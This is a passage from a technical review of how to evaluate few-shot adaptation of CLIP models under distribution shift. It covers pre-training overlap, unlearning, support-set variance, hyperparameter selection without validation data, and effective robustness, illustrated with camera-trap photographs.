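In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) retrained CLIP on LAION-400M, an open collection of image-text pairs from the web, after removing the images most like the test sets. About 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images had near duplicates in LAION-400M, while 0.04% had them in ImageNet's training images. Accuracy rose with similarity, from 35% on sketches with no close counterpart in LAION-400M to 69% on duplicated ones.

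Write $s(t,x)$ for the cosine similarity between the CLIP features of a test image $t$ and a training image $x$. Mayilvahanan and colleagues deleted $x$ if, for any test image $t$,

$$s(t,x)>\max_{x'\in\text{ImageNet}}s(t,x'),$$

so that what remained was no closer to any test image than ImageNet's own training images are. For ImageNet-Sketch this removed 8.3 million of 201 million images, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. For ImageNet-R it removed 5.7 million, and accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. A network trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images, would be expected to get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. Most of CLIP's advantage therefore survived the loss of the closest matches. But the pruning left much of the domain in place. A test sketch of a dog led to the removal of very similar dog sketches, while sketches of cats could stay.

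### Removing renditions from the pre-training data

Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the whole domain. They first had to separate photographs from renditions in a deduplicated version of LAION-400M with 200 million images. They labelled 19,000 random images from it by hand, along with 1,000 from each of twelve test sets. They classed an image as natural if it preserved fine texture, as a rendition if its textures were flat or simplified, and as ambiguous if it was a mixed case, such as a collage or a tattoo on visible skin.

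They then trained domain classifiers on 13,000 of the labelled images and set each classifier's threshold so that 98% of the validation images it assigned to a domain belonged there. At these thresholds, the classifiers found only 41% of the natural validation images and 35% of the renditions. They used the classifiers to build LAION-Natural, with 57 million images, and LAION-Rendition, with 16 million, and left out the remaining 64% of the collection.

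The same classifiers found around 11 million renditions still in the training set that the 2023 study had pruned against all its test sets at once. These remaining images probably explain much of why accuracy fell so little after the pruning.

Some test sets also mixed natural images with renditions. Among 1,000 hand-labelled images from DomainNet's "real" domain, 111 were renditions, and among 1,000 of its paintings, 101 were natural images. ImageNet-Sketch had 49 natural images per 1,000, and ImageNet-R had 22, with another 119 ambiguous. At their default thresholds, the classifiers labelled 9.75% of ImageNet-R as natural, compared with 2.2% by hand, so the hand-labelled figures are safer to use. Mayilvahanan and colleagues used the strict thresholds to make cleaned test sets, keeping only 15,847 of ImageNet-R's 30,000 images.

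They trained CLIP models from scratch on datasets of 57 million images and tested them without any adaptation. These are the average accuracies on the cleaned test sets:

| Pre-training data | Natural test sets | Rendition test sets |
|---|---|---|
| LAION-Natural | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| LAION-Natural with 13 million images replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

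The model pre-trained without renditions was less than half as accurate on renditions, but slightly more accurate on natural images. The lack of renditions probably explains the gap, rather than the lack of ambiguous images in LAION-Natural, because adding only clear renditions closed it (last row). On the original test sets, the drop in accuracy on renditions looked smaller, from 40.7% to 22.0%, probably in part because stray photographs among the renditions helped the model trained on natural images.

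The relative loss was similar for training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect the same for larger sets, which is plausible, but they could not test this because LAION-Natural has only 57 million images.

The model did learn something about renditions from photographs. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance for test sets with hundreds of classes, and models that had seen more natural images needed fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. The model trained on LAION-Natural was also as robust as models trained on ordinary LAION data when tested on other photographs, such as those in ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A. The study therefore undermines claims about robustness to sketches and cartoons more than claims about shifts between photographs. It did not test narrower photographic domains, such as infrared pictures from camera traps.

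### Distance scores and unlearning

Retraining CLIP takes a lot of compute. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) therefore looked for tests that need less compute. They fine-tuned CLIP on ImageNet, evaluated it on 33 datasets, and gave each dataset an out-of-distribution (OOD) score for its distance from ImageNet.

The score is the average of an image part and a class-name part. The image part comes from a classifier designed to become less certain as images get further from its training data. For the class-name part, CLIP classifies each image using the dataset's own class names and ImageNet's together. With $K_T$ for the dataset's names and $K_I$ for ImageNet's, this part is the total probability of the names that ImageNet lacks:

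$$s_{\text{name}}(x)=\sum_{k\in K_T\setminus K_I}P(k\mid x).$$

The combined score correlated at $-0.756$ with the change in accuracy from the zero-shot classifier to the fine-tuned model. Son and colleagues describe this as a correlation with performance after fine-tuning, but their plot shows the change in accuracy. Fine-tuning tended to reduce accuracy more on datasets further from ImageNet. On Stanford Cars, for instance, accuracy fell from 52.2% to 20.0%.

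Son and colleagues argue that the score needs both parts because each part alone correlated more weakly ($-0.099$ for the image part and $-0.608$ for the class-name part). Their published scores don't support this. The image and class-name columns appear to be swapped for every dataset outside the ImageNet family, and correcting this gives correlations of about $-0.78$ for the class-name part and $+0.15$ for the image part. The combined score therefore mostly reflects how unfamiliar the classes are.

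That limits its use when the classes stay the same, since only the image part can then reflect the shift. On the five ImageNet test sets, where the class-name part is zero, the image part roughly followed the change in accuracy. It was 51.6 on ordinary ImageNet images, where fine-tuning raised accuracy by 14.9 points, and 87.7 on ImageNet-A, where fine-tuning lowered it by 8.1. Five datasets are too few to establish a rule. The score measures distance from ImageNet, the fine-tuning data, so it doesn't show whether CLIP saw images like those in the test set during pre-training.

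For that question, Son and colleagues tried unlearning, which means training a model further so that it loses particular knowledge. They attached a small classifier to CLIP's image encoder to tell DomainNet images from random noise, and trained the encoder to make the two indistinguishable. At the same time, they trained CLIP on 595,000 ordinary image-caption pairs to preserve its other abilities. A control model had only the caption training, so comparing the unlearned model with this control separates the effect of unlearning from that of the extra training. Zero-shot accuracy was as follows:

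| Test set | Original | Control | Unlearned | Unlearned minus control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet clip art | 64.3% | 67.0% | 53.0% | −14.0 |
| DomainNet sketches | 57.9% | 57.2% | 45.5% | −11.7 |
| DomainNet photographs | 80.5% | 80.7% | 73.3% | −7.4 |
| ImageNet | 54.2% | 52.0% | 48.8% | −3.2 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 32.3% | 31.5% | 30.7% | −0.8 |
| Average of the 33 datasets | 51.1% | 49.7% | 45.5% | −4.2 |

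The unlearning also lowered accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images and on DomainNet's photographs, but it hardly affected ImageNet-Sketch. It seems to have removed something particular to DomainNet's images rather than knowledge of sketches in general. The size of these side effects is uncertain because other tables in the paper give the unlearned model 46.0% accuracy on ImageNet and 27.4% on ImageNet-Sketch.

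The unlearning was also incomplete. On the sketches in PACS, zero-shot accuracy fell from 83.3% to 30.0%, but fine-tuning the unlearned model on ImageNet raised it to 71.1%. At most about 1% of ImageNet's training images are renditions, so the encoder had probably retained much of what it learned about sketches in pre-training. An unlearned model is therefore not equivalent to one pre-trained without images from that domain, though it can still show that a method depends on pre-training.

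### What carries over to small support sets

Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested zero-shot classifiers, and Son and colleagues fine-tuned on more than a million images, so their figures are not estimates of how much accuracy a 16-shot model would lose. Accuracy on sketches should still depend on pre-training, however, because a support set of sixteen photographs per class contains no sketches for the model to learn from.

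The effect of having seen the test domain in pre-training should be strongest for methods that leave the encoder frozen. When Son and colleagues applied CoOp, the prompt-tuning method, to the original CLIP, it got 84.0% on PACS sketches, but it got only 32.2% when they applied it to the unlearned CLIP. Each score was within about two points of the same model's zero-shot accuracy. A high OOD score for such a method may therefore show only that the method preserved what CLIP learned in pre-training. Comparing the score with the same model's zero-shot accuracy reveals this.

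Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025), in *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, used small support sets of 1 to 16 shots, but they removed classes instead of domains. For each of seven datasets, they weakened the CLIP parameters that mattered much more for that dataset than for others, then applied 13 existing few-shot methods. This reduced CoOp's accuracy, averaged over datasets and shots, from 71.4% to 15.3%. Even with 16 shots, the best of the 13 methods reached only 30.4%. The support and test images came from the same dataset, so in-distribution accuracy fell this much without any shift between them.

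A model that has never seen a sketch can still learn to recognise dogs from other images, so removing a domain from pre-training should usually reduce accuracy less than removing the classes. Unlearning also failed, again, to remove the classes completely. A new method by Kravets and colleagues reached 34.7% accuracy on bird classes that a small CLIP model had unlearned, but 17.5% when they had trained the model without those birds from the start. Their results are therefore a poor estimate of how much accuracy a model would lose from a missing domain, though they are good evidence that few-shot methods rely heavily on pre-training.

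### Checking without access to the pre-training data

The simplest precaution is to test on photographs taken after the model's release and never put online, since these cannot be among its pre-training images. The ecologist's photographs from new traps meet this condition. The pre-training images may still include other people's trap photographs, but the test remains valid because it uses the kind of images the ecologist wants to classify. That overlap would matter if the ecologist used the result to predict accuracy on thermal images, for example.

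The ecologist can then check how well the model already connects each photograph with its species. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) defines an alignment score for this. The score is the cosine similarity, before adaptation, between the features of an image and the features of its correct class name. Computing it requires labelled test images but no pre-training data. Across five collections of domains, the score predicted accuracy after fine-tuning much better than similarity to the nearest image in LAION-400M did.

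Teterwak and colleagues discarded images with alignment scores below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those with scores above 0.4, which often contained the class name as text. They split the rest at 0.21. On the camera-trap photographs of TerraIncognita, the fine-tuning method CLIPood got 63.5% right in the well-aligned group and 19.9% in the poorly aligned group. A model trained on all locations, including the test location, got 93.4% and 83.2%. The poorly aligned photographs were therefore somewhat harder inherently, but this accounts for only about ten of the 44 points between the groups. These models used full training sets, so the gap may differ for models trained with sixteen shots.

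The threshold of 0.21 suits one particular CLIP model, so the ecologist should rank the test photographs by score and compare the upper and lower halves, ideally within each species, because some species names align better than others. A score may be low because the model saw few such photographs, the animal is hard to make out, or web captions use another name for the species. The ecologist can quickly check the last cause by trying both the common and the scientific name. A second score, the distance of each test photograph from the support photographs in feature space, helps to distinguish a shift from the support set from a shift from the pre-training data. If the model does well on photographs that are far from the support set but well aligned, its knowledge of them probably came from pre-training.

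The most direct check is to repeat the adaptation on models with known training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues have released suitable models for sketches and other renditions. An evaluator can apply the same method and support set to the CLIP trained on LAION-Natural and to the one trained on a random sample of the same size. If OOD accuracy is high only with the second model, that accuracy depends on the model having seen renditions in pre-training.

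That pair does not isolate camera-trap images. A network pre-trained only on ImageNet is an easier substitute, since anyone can search its training images for camera-trap photographs, but the comparison has to allow for its lower ID accuracy. A laboratory could build a new pair of CLIP models, but the ecologist probably could not. The annotator labelled 750 to 1,000 images an hour, so labelling 19,000 images would take 19 to 25 hours. Training each model took Mayilvahanan and colleagues nearly 300 GPU hours on average.

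## Drawing support sets and setting hyperparameters without a validation set

Two ecologists could adapt the same model by the same method and get quite different classifiers because they happened to label different photographs. Their results would also depend on hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training. The most important are usually the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, and the number of epochs, or passes through the support set. People normally choose these using a validation set, a separate collection of labelled images, but someone with only sixteen labels per class doesn't have one.

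### How much accuracy varies between support sets

In *Benchmarking Few-shot Transferability of Pre-trained Models with Improved Evaluation Protocols*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned DINOv2-small, an image encoder pre-trained without labels, on random support sets from the satellite dataset EuroSAT. With one image per class, the 95% range for accuracy from a single support set ran from below 50% to above 80%. They point out that earlier studies usually drew one or three support sets and reported the average without error bars, so another random seed could have reversed the ranking of the methods.

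Accuracy varies less between support draws when there are more shots. *LAMP* (Ye, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) adapts CLIP by combining predictions from several layers of its frozen image encoder. Its baseline uses only the final layer. The baseline's average accuracy over eleven datasets had a standard deviation across three support draws of 0.47 points at one shot and 0.09 at sixteen. Accuracy on any one dataset varies more, because averaging over datasets cancels out much of the random variation.

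For $n$ independent draws with standard deviation $s$, the 95% interval for mean accuracy is

$$\bar A \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt n},$$

where $t_{n-1}$ comes from the t distribution and is large when $n$ is small. A range from 50% to 80% implies a standard deviation of about 8 points, which gives these margins:

| Support draws | $t_{n-1}$ | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | ±19.9 points |
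| 10 | 2.26 | ±5.7 points |
| 30 | 2.05 | ±3.0 points |
| 600 | 1.96 | ±0.6 points |

Luo and colleagues therefore built FEWTRANS, a benchmark with 600 tasks from each of ten datasets. For most datasets, a task has between two and fifteen randomly chosen classes. Each class gets at most ten support images, and the number differs between classes. Most of the published margins of error are close to ±1 point, which implies that accuracy has a standard deviation of about 12 points between tasks. Some of that variation comes from changing the classes, since two classes are easier to tell apart than fifteen. An ecologist with a fixed list of species only needs to resample the photographs, not the classes.

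The ten datasets include ImageNet-Sketch and a collection of doodles, but the support and test images for each task always come from the same dataset. FEWTRANS is useful for comparing methods, but it therefore does not test robustness to shift. Luo and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Comparing methods on the same draws

Far fewer draws are needed if every method adapts to the same support sets. Suppose two methods each have standard deviation $s$, and their accuracies on shared draws have correlation $\rho$. The difference between them then has standard deviation

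$$s_D=s\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

With $s=8$, the difference has a standard deviation of 11.3 points if each method uses its own draws ($\rho=0$). Estimating the mean difference to within one point then takes about 490 draws per method. If the methods share their draws and $\rho=0.95$, the standard deviation is 2.5 points and about 28 draws are enough.

In the one-shot results of Ye and colleagues, the baseline averaged 71.17% and the new method 72.18%, each with a standard deviation near 0.47, but the gain had a standard deviation of only 0.06. Treating the two sets of results as unrelated would give a margin of about ±1.1 points around the one-point gain, while the paired calculation gives ±0.15. Pairing helps less when a support set that suits one method does not suit the other. On SUN397, a dataset of scenes, the four-shot gain averaged 1.5 points but had a standard deviation of 2.9, so the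 margin from three draws is about ±7 points.

Luo and colleagues gave every method the same sequence of tasks, so their results are paired. However, they treat overlapping intervals as a sign that methods perform alike, which is weak evidence when the tasks are shared. In their own paired test, LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original weights, was 0.85 points ahead of full fine-tuning ($p=9\times10^{-7}$).

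Luo and colleagues call this gap negligible because Cohen's $d$, the mean difference divided by its standard deviation across tasks, was only 0.22. But $d$ shrinks as tasks get noisier, even if the gap stays the same, so the gap is better judged in points of accuracy. The published statistics also appear to come from 50 tasks per dataset, not the stated 600. On aircraft photographs, for example, $d=0.10$ and $p=0.49$. In a paired test $t=d\sqrt n$, so 50 tasks give $t=0.7$, which matches that $p$-value, whereas 600 would give $t=2.4$ and $p$ of about 0.01. They found no significant difference on six of the ten datasets, but with 600 tasks most of those gaps would have been significant.

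### More draws do not replace more test locations

When the test images come from new places, those places are a sample too. With $n$ support draws and $m$ test locations, the standard error of the average is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{s_{\text{draw}}^2}{n}+\frac{s_{\text{location}}^2}{m}},$$

ignoring any tendency for particular support sets to suit particular locations.

In *Dual-Path Stable Soft Prompt Generation for Domain Generalization*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested zero-shot CLIP on TerraIncognita, where its accuracy had a standard deviation of 13 points across the four camera-trap locations. If an adapted model's accuracy had the same standard deviation between locations, and one of 8 points between support-set draws, its mean accuracy over 600 draws tested at four locations would have a standard error of 6.7 points. Testing ten draws at twenty locations would reduce the standard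 error to 3.9 points.

The same problem affects rankings. Zhang and colleagues' prompt-generating method averaged 52.5% on TerraIncognita, compared with 51.5% for MaPLe. It led by 3.6 and 4.7 points at two locations and trailed by 2.4 and 1.7 at the other two. If the locations are treated as a random sample, a 95% interval for the average difference runs from about −5 to +7 points, so either method could be better.

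Training also adds random variation. Zhang and colleagues found that earlier prompt-generating methods produced noticeably different prompts for the same image when only the random seed changed. In many studies a new seed changes both the support set and the training run, so the reported spread combines both sources of variation. This combined spread is fine for comparing methods, but someone who has already labelled a support set can reduce only the variation from training, for example by averaging several runs.

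### Good settings differ between draws

Luo and colleagues searched for the best settings on each of ten one-shot support sets from EuroSAT, using the same classes and starting model each time. The best number of epochs ranged from 15 to 40. The best learning rate ranged from 0.000002 to 0.00005 for the encoder and from 0.01 to 0.2 for the new classifier.

On one of the support sets, accuracy varied from about 20% to over 60% across settings in these ranges, and it often halved when a learning rate went above the range that worked well. The number of epochs that worked best on average also differed between datasets, from 10 for human actions to 50 for plant diseases.

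Cross-validation is the usual remedy when there is no validation set. One splits the support set into parts, or folds, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining one, and repeats until each fold has been the test set. With one shot, each class has only one image, so it cannot be split. With five shots and five folds, each run trains on only four images per class, and settings that suit four may not suit five. The estimate is also noisy. EuroSAT has ten classes, so a five-shot support set has 50 images, and at 70% accuracy the standard error is about 6.5 percentage points. Luo and colleagues found that five-fold cross-validation chose worse settings than the dataset's average best ones, especially with few shots.

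### Averaging over settings

Their alternative is to keep a whole range of settings, which they call a hyperparameter ensemble. It has four steps:

1. Find the settings that work best on average on a held-out dataset, one that is neither the pre-training data nor the target.
2. Build a grid around them. Each learning rate appears at its best value, at five times that value and at a fifth of it. For the epochs, add 10 to the best number and use a third, two thirds and all of the total, so that a best value of 20 gives 10, 20 and 30.
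3. Adapt a separate copy of the model with every combination, always on the same support set.
4. For each test image, average the copies' logits (the raw class scores before the softmax) and choose the class with the highest average.

With $N$ combinations and $g_i(x)$ for the logits from copy $i$, the prediction is

$$\hat y=\arg\max_k\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N g_{i,k}(x).$$

Two learning rates and the number of epochs give 27 combinations, although Luo and colleagues say elsewhere that all methods used nine. They tested nine learning-rate combinations on 50 one-shot tasks from EuroSAT. Accuracy ranged from 42.48% to 71.01% and averaged 59.98%. The ensemble got 70.21%, close to the best single combination, which one could only have chosen with the test labels. On aircraft photographs, the ensemble got 63.39% and the best single combination got 61.92%.

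The ensemble averages the copies' logits, so one badly trained copy can outweigh the others. Suppose two copies give "coyote" and "bobcat" logits of (2, 1), and a third, trained at too high a learning rate, gives (0, 6). The averages are 1.3 and 2.7, so the ensemble predicts bobcat although two of the three copies predict coyote. Luo and colleagues welcome this effect, since a method that fails at many settings is risky for a user who can't tune it. In their data, though, the correlation between a method's sensitivity to its settings and its loss from averaging was only 0.38.

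Nine fine-tuned encoders take about nine times as long to run on each photograph as one. The added time is much smaller if the encoder stays frozen, because the copies can share its features. Nobody has shown that the ensemble comes as close to the best single setting when the test images shift as it does without a shift.

### Choosing settings when the test images shift

Researchers most often choose hyperparameters on a large ID validation set, so a "few-shot" result can depend on many more labels than its name suggests. *The Blending Ratio Is Not Where the Performance Is* (2026) traces this practice to CoOp's evaluation protocol. Ye and colleagues also followed it, and measured how much it affected their four-shot results. On EuroSAT, they adapted the model on 40 labelled images (four per class) and chose its settings on the full validation split of 5,400 (540 per class).

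They then repeated the search with fewer validation labels, using ten new support draws and two encoders:

| Validation images per class (EuroSAT) | Gain over baseline, ViT-B/16 | Gain over baseline, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 540 | 5.3 points | 6.7 points |
| 4 | 3.3 points | 4.9 points |

With one validation image per class, the search chose the baseline in 19 of 20 cases, so almost all of the gain disappeared. *A Closer Look at the Few-Shot Adaptation of Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) proposes counting validation labels as shots. A 16-shot method that also uses four validation images per class should be compared with methods that train on 20 images per class.

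Choosing settings on the ID test images adds a further bias. Ye and colleagues chose their ImageNet settings on the same 50,000 images they used for scoring. Their baseline was among the candidates, so the new method could not score below it on those images. They made no further choices on ImageNetV2 or ImageNet-Sketch, so the method could have scored below the baseline there, but it gained between 0.5 and 0.9 points.

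Under a shift, any ID validation set also rests on the assumption that the settings with the highest ID accuracy have high OOD accuracy. Wang, Liu and Kong (2025), in *Enabling Validation for Robust Few-Shot Recognition*, provide some evidence on this. They fine-tuned CLIP's image encoder on sixteen images per ImageNet class and tested it on the four usual variants:

| How they chose the final model | ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy |
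|---|---|---|
| No validation: stop after 50 epochs | 72.32% | 59.33% |
| ID test images | 72.82% | 60.66% |
| Support images plus images retrieved from the web | 72.58% | 60.94% |

Tuning on ID images raised OOD accuracy by 1.3 points over the default, mainly because 50 epochs was far too long. A zero-shot classifier with customised prompts got 60.04% on the same OOD tests, so fine-tuning looked harmful with the default settings but slightly helpful with tuned ones. The third row's lead over the second is only 0.28 points, which could easily be chance without repeated draws.

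Selecting on labelled OOD data comes closest to the user's goal, but if the data come from the test domain, that domain is no longer unseen and the result is an upper limit. Anyone with those labels could also add them to the support set. A fairer option is to select on one shift and test on another, which assumes that the two respond similarly to the settings. Wang and colleagues did this with their own selection score, using ImageNetV2 to choose the stopping point. Accuracy was 2.0 points higher on ImageNet-A and 2.4 points higher on ImageNet-R than when they stopped after 50 epochs.

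One can also choose the settings on a held-out dataset and use them everywhere. This needs no labels from the target, but Luo and colleagues found that the best settings differ between datasets even without a shift. Comparing methods this way favours those that still work well with poor settings or happen to suit the held-out dataset. The held-out dataset is more useful if it contains the same kind of shift as the target, as iWildCam does for new camera traps.

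Developers may have tuned their published defaults on the same benchmarks, so using these defaults does not necessarily avoid selection. The defaults can also be badly wrong for a new task, as the default of 50 epochs was here.

The method in the last row of the table uses the web as a substitute for validation data. Wang and colleagues retrieved about 50 images per class from LAION-400M. As fine-tuning went on, accuracy rose on the support images and fell on the retrieved ones, so the support images alone favoured the last epoch and the retrieved images alone favoured no adaptation at all. Their score, gF1, balances the two. For the saved model at epoch $t$, let $g_t$ be its accuracy on the support images minus the lowest value at any epoch, and $r_t$ the same quantity for the retrieved images. Then

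$$\text{gF1}_t=\frac{2g_tr_t}{g_t+r_t}.$$

Suppose support accuracy rises from 70% before training to 85% and then 99%, while accuracy on the retrieved images falls from 75% to 72% and then 60%. The middle model has $g=15$ and $r=12$, so its score is 13.3. The first and last models both score zero, because each has the lowest value on one of the two measures. In their experiment, Wang and colleagues used gF1 to decide when to stop training, and stopped after three epochs.

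This also means gF1 can't select the unadapted model when that model has the lowest support accuracy. At the camera traps that Jeon and colleagues studied, plain fine-tuning was often worse than no adaptation, and gF1 would not have shown this. The score also depends on whether web images of each class are a good check on what the model should retain. That is more plausible for ImageNet's sketches and renditions, which resemble images on the web, than for infrared photographs of half-hidden animals. Wang and colleagues do report similar conclusions on satellite images, where they adapted models on images from the Americas and tested them on images from Africa and Europe.

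### What recent studies report

Few of these studies combine a real shift with enough draws and realistic selection:

| Study | Shift tested | Repetitions | Data used to choose settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | ImageNet to two variants | 3 draws | ImageNet test images |
| Wang and colleagues | ImageNet to four variants; four other benchmarks | Single figures in the main results, no spread | ID test images for most rival methods; support and retrieved images for their own |
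| Zhang and colleagues | Leave one domain out | Average of 3 runs, no spread | Validation images |
| Luo and colleagues | None | 600 tasks per dataset | Held-out dataset, then an ensemble |

Wang and colleagues mark which rival methods they tuned on ID test images and call those results over-optimistic. This tuning favours the rivals, so it can't explain why their own method leads. But a few rivals weren't tuned, so the ranking among the rivals is hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues don't say which domain their validation images came from. If they came from the test domain, the results overestimate accuracy at a new site.

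### Drawing and tuning for the camera traps

The ecologist can compare methods on iWildCam before using any of the project's own labels. Its 243 training cameras can be split into 24 separate groups of ten. Each group supplies one support set, and every method should adapt to all 24. If the paired standard deviation is 2.5 points, as in the earlier example, the margin of error on the difference between two methods is about ±1.1 points. Drawing repeatedly from the same ten cameras would make the results look more consistent than they are, because the support sets would share backgrounds and even photographs. The ecologist can choose settings on half of the 48 test cameras and report accuracy on the other half.

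The ecologist can then confirm the settings on the project's own 480 photographs, again holding out two of the ten traps at a time. If accuracy over all five pairs is 70%, its standard error is at least 2 percentage points.

That is too noisy for a search over many settings. If 27 settings were equally good and their errors were independent, the one that scored best would appear about four points better than it was. The errors are partly shared, so the actual bias would be smaller, but it is still safer to compare only three or four settings that did well on iWildCam, along with the unadapted model.

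## Scoring robustness

Once the test data, support sets and settings are fixed, each model has an ID accuracy and an OOD accuracy. Neither the OOD accuracy alone nor the drop from ID to OOD is a reliable measure of robustness.

Taori and colleagues illustrate this with two imaginary models. One gets 80% right on the standard test set and 75% on the shifted one, while the other gets 90% and 76%. The second has slightly higher OOD accuracy, even though its accuracy dropped 14 points under the shift and the first model's dropped only 5. It may have the one-point lead because it is a better classifier in general.

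The drop from ID to OOD accuracy can also mislead. In *Benchmarking Low-Shot Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (Singh, Sarangmath and colleagues, 2023), zero-shot CLIP got 50.5% right on Camelyon17's ID images and 51.6% on its OOD images. Camelyon17 has two classes, tumour and no tumour, so the model avoided a drop only because it was close to guessing on both sets. Dividing OOD accuracy by ID accuracy has the same weakness, since a model that guesses on both sets gets a perfect ratio.

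### Effective and relative robustness

Taori and colleagues proposed comparing a model's OOD accuracy with what its ID accuracy would lead one to expect. The expectation comes from a set of standard models, trained without any measure meant to improve robustness. For an ID accuracy $x$, the expected OOD accuracy is

$$\beta(x)=\sigma\big(w\,\text{logit}(x)+b\big),\qquad \text{logit}(x)=\ln\frac{x}{1-x},\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

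To find $w$ and $b$, one takes the logit of each standard model's two accuracies, plots the pairs and fits a straight line by least squares. The logit is there because accuracy cannot exceed 100%, which a straight line through the raw percentages eventually would. (Singh and colleagues print it as $\ln\frac{1}{1-x}$, a misprint that would give wrong results if copied into code.)

Effective robustness $\rho$ is the OOD accuracy above this expectation. Relative robustness $\tau$ is the change in OOD accuracy from a baseline model $f_0$ to the adapted model $f$:

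$$\rho(f)=A_{\text{OOD}}(f)-\beta\big(A_{\text{ID}}(f)\big),\qquad \tau(f)=A_{\text{OOD}}(f)-A_{\text{OOD}}(f_0).$$

The line is useful because many ordinary changes leave a model on it. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of *Accuracy on the Line*, changing model size, training length or the amount of training data moved models along a single line ($R^2=0.99$). A method that only moves a model up the line makes it more accurate but not more robust in this sense.

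As an example, suppose $w=1$ and $b=-1.5$, which are invented values, not fitted to any models. With $w=1$, the shift multiplies the odds of a right answer by $e^{b}$, here about 0.22. In tests by Wang and colleagues, zero-shot CLIP got 66.75% on ImageNet, which is odds of 2.01. Its expected OOD odds are then 0.448, or an accuracy of 30.9%. Its actual average on the four ImageNet variants was 57.15%, so $\rho$ is 26.2 points.

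Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned the top layers of the image encoder on small support sets. The same calculation gives:

| Images per class | ID accuracy | Average OOD accuracy | Drop | $\rho$ (assumed line) | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (zero-shot) | 66.75% | 57.15% | 9.6 | 26.2 | – |
| 4 | 71.64% | 60.98% | 10.7 | 24.9 | +3.83 |
| 8 | 72.87% | 60.62% | 12.3 | 23.1 | +3.47 |
| 16 | 74.29% | 61.21% | 13.1 | 22.0 | +4.06 |

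With sixteen images per class, OOD accuracy rose by 4.1 points, but effective robustness fell by 4.2 points because the higher ID accuracy raised the expected OOD accuracy by 8.3 points.

For deployment, OOD accuracy matters more than $\rho$. The fine-tuned model has a lower $\rho$ than the zero-shot classifier, but it is more accurate on both in-distribution and OOD images, so it is the better choice for any mixture of the two.

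The fall in $\rho$ does help in deciding which photographs to label next. Going from four to sixteen images per class raised ID accuracy by 2.65 points but OOD accuracy by only 0.23. An ecologist who saw this pattern would probably gain more from labelling photographs from new traps than from labelling more from the original ten.

A model that has not specialised can also reach a high $\rho$ more easily. Radford and colleagues found that adapting CLIP to ImageNet raised its ImageNet accuracy by 9.2 points but slightly reduced its average robustness. Across their experiments, high effective robustness seemed to come from limiting the training data specific to one distribution, which also lowered accuracy on that distribution.

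Taori and colleagues count a method as useful only if both $\rho$ and $\tau$ are positive. A positive $\rho$ alone is not enough. On one test of small changes between video frames, networks trained to resist adversarial changes to their input had an average $\rho$ of 6.7 points but an average $\tau$ of −8.5. For methods built on CLIP, a positive $\rho$ is also too easy to achieve. In the example above, a method could lose 20 points of effective robustness and still have a positive $\rho$, so the change in $\rho$ from the zero-shot classifier is more informative than the sign of $\rho$.

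The value of $\tau$ depends on the baseline. Adapting on sixteen images per class raised OOD accuracy by 1.2 points over zero-shot CLIP with customised prompts, instead of 4.1. The customised prompts also raised ID accuracy to 69.64%, so under the assumed line they left $\rho$ at 26.2.

### When the line fails

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in (transformed) OOD accuracy that the line accounts for. Singh and colleagues got 0.94 on ImageNet and 0.96 on iWildCam, but 0.50 on Camelyon17. *Accuracy on the Line* reports that models with 95% ID accuracy on Camelyon17's tissue images had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%, and that the variation remained large after averaging ten training runs of each model. Pre-training on ImageNet did not strengthen the correlation. Strong data augmentation, which alters the training images at random, reduced the variation without removing it.

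With a fit that poor, a positive $\rho$ means little. Singh and colleagues advise prioritizing $\tau$, which doesn't require a fitted line. Even when the fit is good, they compare $\rho$ with the scatter of the standard models around the line before calling it significant. This seems the right practice everywhere.

The choice of standard models also matters. *Accuracy on the Line* reports that on iWildCam, networks pre-trained on ImageNet follow a different line from networks trained from scratch. The ecologist's model is pre-trained, so comparing it with a line fitted to networks trained from scratch would mistake an advantage of pre-training for an effect of the adaptation method. On ImageNet-A, where accuracy starts to rise steeply at ResNet-50's level, Taori and colleagues fitted separate lines below and above that level.

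*ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (2022) reports inverse correlations on Camelyon17 and on four of five other datasets. Choosing the model with the best ID accuracy would then tend to give poor OOD accuracy. One possible cause is a combination of wrong labels and a misleading cue. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) used digits whose colour usually matched the label in training but did so less often in the test. The usual positive correlation between ID and OOD accuracy held when the labels were clean or training stopped early, but not when models fitted every training label, including the wrong ones. A model can easily fit all of a small support set, so a few mislabelled photographs might have a similar effect in few-shot work, though these experiments did not test that.

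Even a line that fits a whole test set well can hide groups of similar images on which higher ID accuracy does not go with higher OOD accuracy. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, found such groups in common OOD test sets. Because they searched for these groups specifically, their results do not show how often a user would meet one.

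*Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that many benchmarks show a strong linear relationship between accuracy on the original and shifted test data because they contain no shift that would lower the accuracy of a model relying on misleading cues. Effective robustness is meaningful only when the line fits well, but a good fit may indicate that the benchmark leaves out the most harmful shifts.

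### Is zero-shot CLIP more robust, or tested on the wrong ID set?

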